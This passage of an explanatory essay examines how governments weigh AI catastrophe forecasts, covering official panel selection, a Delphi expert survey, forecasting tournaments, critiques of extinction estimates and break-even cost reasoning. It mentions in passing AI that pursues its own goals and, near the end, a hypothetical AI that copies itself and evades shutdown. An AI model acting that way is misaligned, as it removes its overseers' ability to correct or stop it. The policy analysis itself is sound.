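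In Clancy's study, the choice between the two groups' forecasts can change the conclusion only when the risk of extinction is included. When he counted only ordinary deaths from engineered pandemics, the benefits of faster science outweighed the harm on either group's forecasts. When he added the risk of extinction, the experts' forecasts made faster science harmful if the future is worth more than about 100 to 500 years of humanity's present welfare. On the superforecasters' forecasts, that threshold was at least 20,000 years.

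## Whose AI risk judgments do governments and companies use?

Clancy could compare two groups' forecasts because both had answered the same questions. Governments usually appoint advisers rather than start from a set of forecasts, and the three main international bodies that advise them on AI choose people almost entirely by reputation.

### How official panels pick their members

Governments requested the International AI Safety Report, a survey of research on advanced AI, at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, appoints the writers and has the final say over the text. Each country at the summit nominates one member of an advisory panel, which comments on drafts. The panel's members include Canada's chief science adviser and a professor from the University of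 São Paulo, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice. Advisers who still disagree with the near-final draft can put their objections in a footnote or an appendix.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI produces a yearly assessment of the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) calls for members with "outstanding expertise". The 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The UN's *Open Call for Candidates* lists "foresight and scenario-building" among the desired fields of expertise but doesn't mention past forecasts.

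The EU's scientific panel has the most direct influence because it can formally warn the AI Office that a model poses a systemic risk. The AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. In its *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025), the European Commission counts forecasting AI capabilities and risks as relevant expertise but doesn't ask how accurate an applicant's forecasts have been.

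| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The chair picks the writers; governments nominate advisers | The Secretary-General recommends; the General Assembly appoints | The European Commission |
| Qualifications | A range of expertise, with no set minimum | "Outstanding expertise" in AI or a related field | A PhD or equivalent experience, and "proven scientific impact" |
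| Independence | Transparency about contributors' interests | Candidates disclose conflicts of interest | No job or contract with an AI provider, plus a public declaration of interests |
| Regional balance | One adviser per participating country | At most two members per nationality | One to three members per participating European country |
| Scored forecasting record | Not required | Not required | Not required |

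The last row is partly reasonable, because all three bodies mainly assess research, and a person can do that well without being a good forecaster. But the EU panel's warnings are themselves judgments about what might happen. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires at least a simple majority of the members to support a warning, so each member's vote counts equally, whatever their past accuracy.

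The Commission could also consider members' track records with little extra effort. Members serve renewable two-year terms, so it could ask each of them to forecast a few dozen events in the first year, such as benchmark scores or the number of serious incidents, and check the results before renewing anyone. Even this short test could reveal badly overconfident members.

The three bodies also aren't independent. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and, according to the European Commission, sits on the EU panel. If all three give the same warning, a minister shouldn't count it as three separate judgments.

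### The MIT study's 18 catastrophic risks

Surveys of credentialed experts can produce far more alarming numbers than the forecasting panels do. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The study ran for three rounds in late 2025 with 272 participants from 37 countries. Participants needed either two years in a relevant role or three substantial research contributions.

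Participants considered 24 kinds of AI risk, such as fraud, loss of privacy and AI that pursues its own goals. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the next five years. They did this once on the assumption that current practices continue, and once assuming that governments and companies make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. On the first assumption, 18 of the 24 risks had an average probability of catastrophe of at least 10%. The table shows four of the highest:

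| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, current practices | With practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%, and the Delphi study's highest figure is about 70 times as large. But the two surveys define a catastrophe very differently. The panel's definition requires the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. The Delphi study's definition requires only one million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses, or severe damage to democratic norms. A Delphi participant who expects AI to help a government entrench itself could therefore give a high probability without expecting anyone to die.

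The Forecasting Research Institute's question about smaller AI disasters, with a threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, comes closer to the study's definition. Experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Multiplying this by their 62% chance of one by 2050 gives about 15%, which is in the same range as the Delphi figures. The questions still differ, since 50 deaths is a much lower threshold than a million and the panel's question leaves out damage to democracy. Even so, most of the apparent 70-fold disagreement disappears when the questions are similar.

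The Delphi study also reports means, which a few very high answers can raise a lot, while the panel reports medians. Saeri and colleagues found that participants disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic outcomes, so the mean and the median can differ most there.

It would also be wrong to add up the 18 risks, because the categories overlap. For example, an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon could belong under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but Saeri and colleagues warn that the study didn't measure the combined probability.

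They acknowledge that their participants are specialists without a forecasting record, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. Of the 826 people they invited through trackable channels, 20% completed the survey. Participants also rated only the risks they considered themselves expert in, which may be the ones that worry them most.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most established risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Whether it is depends on the size of the harm. A 10% chance of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $10 billion, so it would be worth spending up to $5 billion to halve the risk. It would be worth spending far more to halve a 10% chance of 800 million deaths.

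### Forecasts and warnings in use

The clearest public example of governments using scored forecasters is the International AI Safety Report. Its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a pilot study on whether AI progress could speed up so much that six years of advances would fit into two. Superforecasters gave this an 8% chance and AI forecasting experts 20%. The report gives both numbers instead of averaging them, so readers can see how much the two groups' estimates differ.

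Their own projections show the limits of choosing writers by reputation. They wrote that AI could complete software tasks that take a person 30 minutes, with 80% success, and that it would manage hours-long projects by 2027 or 2028 if the trend of the past six years continued. In May 2026, three months after publication, METR measured AI completing tasks that take a person just over three hours. The writers had extended the slower long-run trend, as many forecasters on the institute's panel probably had.

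The Forecasting Research Institute says it has advised US national security officials, and has advised AI companies on when more capable models need stronger safeguards. It keeps most of the details confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the forecasts changed any decisions. In one public example, Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, cited the 2022 tournament when it asked researchers to build better tests of AI.

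Prominent people's warnings reach the public much more easily. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

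In a lawsuit, a warning can matter even if it is a poor forecast. An executive's estimate of a 25% chance of disaster is good evidence of what the executive believed while selling the product, even though it is weak evidence of the actual risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that in March 2026 Metaculus users put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI accounting for about three percentage points. These figures are lower than the 10% to 25% that some company leaders have mentioned, but they are not evidence of what those leaders knew.

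People who use these warnings don't always trust those who issue them. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter* criticises OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies for warning of a "limited window" to prepare for AI cyberattacks while fighting safeguards. A regulator can accept a warning while doubting the motives behind it, and can trust what company heads say about their systems' abilities without letting them choose the remedy.

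### The case against using extinction estimates at all

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the chance that AI wipes out humanity, whether they come from professors or superforecasters. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments owe people a justification for limiting their freedom, and that a forecaster's estimate of 10% isn't one unless the forecaster can explain the number.

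They describe three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. A physicist can combine a reliable theory with observations of small asteroids to estimate how often large ones hit the Earth, but nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop. That leaves personal judgment, which varied enormously in the 2022 tournament. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave estimates too close to zero to see on the tournament's graph.

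They argue that a track record can't fill the gap, because it is hard to tell from scores whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. They imagine events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. One forecaster always states the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to reliably tell the two apart by Brier score.

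That number is so large partly because their two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in the outcomes swamps the tiny difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out. Let $\epsilon$ be the second forecaster's 1% floor. The average gap between their scores is $\epsilon^3/3$ per question, and the variance of the gap is about $\epsilon^4/3$. For the better forecaster to come out ahead 95% of the time, we need

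$$n \approx 1.645^2\times\frac{\epsilon^4/3}{(\epsilon^3/3)^2} = \frac{8.1}{\epsilon^2}\approx 81{,}000$$

If the test consists only of events with true probabilities below 1%, the number of questions falls to about 800. Few people would answer that many, but an AI system could, and Lee and colleagues' simulated worlds can supply them. It is therefore possible in principle to measure whether forecasters exaggerate rare risks. A harder problem is that a forecaster who judges rare events well in a city-building game may still misjudge AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also make this point, which is the stronger part of their argument.

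Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because selection may push up the forecasters' estimates as well as the AI researchers'. They leave aside reasons why the estimates might be too low, because they think those who want to restrict people's freedom bear the burden of proof. If governments do use the estimates, they would prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. They don't object to forecasts of AI milestones, where forecasters can demonstrate skill. Both contributed to the International AI Safety Report, Kapoor as a writer and Narayanan as a senior adviser.

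### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI Snake Oil, objected that uncertainty works in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor say restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident about what raises it. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and Englander asked for policies that would also help if it is high.

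An earlier paper, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), gives a more general reply, using the example of the engineers who warned NASA about the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986. They had no large statistical trials to rely on either. Managing risk often means working with rough and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. But the engineers had physical evidence from earlier flights, so their case was stronger than that of someone estimating the risk from AI systems that don't exist yet.

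A minister who leaves AI unregulated because the risk seems "negligible" has made an estimate without giving a number, and nobody can check it. A written probability can look more scientific than it is, so it seems best to publish the number with its range and reasons, as Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to do.

Another difficulty, raised by one reader of their essay, is that ministers need to know how much a particular measure would change the risk, which they can't learn from an overall estimate of doom. The institute's survey on AI and biological risks is more useful because participants estimated the risk of a major epidemic both with and without safeguards. The Delphi study's two scenarios were meant to allow a similar comparison, but Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have imagined different safeguards.

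### Accuracy isn't the only reason to listen to someone

Good forecasters have a claim to be heard on how likely a catastrophe is, but their accuracy gives them no special say in how much risk people should accept. Similarly, an actuary who accurately estimates the risk of skydiving has no right to decide whether someone else should take it up.

People who would be harmed have the strongest claim to a say in how much risk is acceptable. Participants in the Delphi study thought AI users and the wider public were the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, while developers of general-purpose AI and governments were the most responsible for dealing with them. This division is normal in aviation and medicine, where laws and liability make the responsible companies pay for their mistakes. Saeri and colleagues think comparable rules for AI are new or missing.

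Narayanan and Kapoor's principle about justification can also support the other side. If a government must explain to a company why it blocked a model's release, it should also be able to explain to the public why it let a company put their lives at risk. The principle alone doesn't settle which side should win when the risk is uncertain.

Specialists' conflicts of interest are another reason to look beyond accuracy. The EU rules exclude people who work for or have contracts with AI providers, while the UN resolution only requires candidates to disclose such interests. Minkara notes that the UN panel includes members from the private sector. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested a compromise of at most three industry-linked experts in each working group, with separate advisory councils for industry and civil society. Excluding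 company staff protects trust in a panel, but it removes the people who have seen unreleased models. A panel could take evidence from them without giving them a vote.

Regional quotas also add legitimacy, because governments are more likely to accept findings from a body that includes their own citizens. They may not reduce accuracy much, since credentials are a weak guide to who will forecast well and the UN had about 65 candidates for each place. They could even improve accuracy if members from different countries read different sources and so share fewer mistakes.

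Accountability is harder to arrange. A forecaster who is badly wrong loses points and a panel member may lose their seat, but only a minister has to answer to voters. Ministers should therefore be able to defend a decision with more than a forecaster's score.

### Using a range instead of one number

Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, in which AI progress by 2030 stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They treat all four as plausible instead of making a single forecast. They also describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed.

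A minister can treat estimates of catastrophe in the same way, by working out how high the probability would have to be for a measure to be worth its cost. If the measure costs $C$ and removes a fraction $f$ of the risk of a disaster that does damage $L$, the break-even probability is

$$p^* = \frac{C}{f L}$$

Suppose an AI catastrophe kills 800 million people and the government values each life at $1 million, so $L$ is $800 trillion. The costs and effects below are invented:

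| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reporting of AI incidents | $10 billion | 1% | 0.125% |
| Licences for the most capable models | $1 trillion | 5% | 2.5% |
| A ban on more capable models | $80 trillion | 80% | 12.5% |

Four estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 use the same definition of catastrophe. The 2022 superforecasters gave 0.73%, the 2026 expert panel 2%, the 2022 AI experts 5% and the institute's four AI models 6%. Incident reporting is worth its cost under all four estimates, so the minister doesn't need to decide whom to believe to judge it. The ban isn't worth its cost under any of them, though also counting future generations could change that.

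Only the decision on licences depends on whose estimate counts. Averaging the four estimates gives 3.4%, which would justify approving the licences but hide that two of the four sources support rejecting them. The minister would do better to examine the share of the risk that licences would remove, which is also uncertain. If further research put that share at 20% instead of 5%, the break-even probability would fall to about 0.6%, and even the superforecasters' estimate would justify the cost. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions increase the risk, no estimate would justify the licences.

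The government could also do some of the work now by drafting the licensing rules, training inspectors and saying in advance what evidence would bring the rules into force, such as an independent finding that an AI can copy itself and evade shutdown. Governments can sometimes act quickly once they decide to, as the US government did on 12 June 2026 when it suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Training inspectors takes much longer, so it makes sense to begin before the evidence arrives.

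The results of using a range still depend on the choice of sources, because one extreme estimate can stretch it. If the minister adds someone who estimates the risk at one in a million, even incident reporting no longer passes under every estimate, while adding someone who estimates it at 50% means the ban passes under one. The minister should therefore publish the rule for including sources before seeing their numbers.
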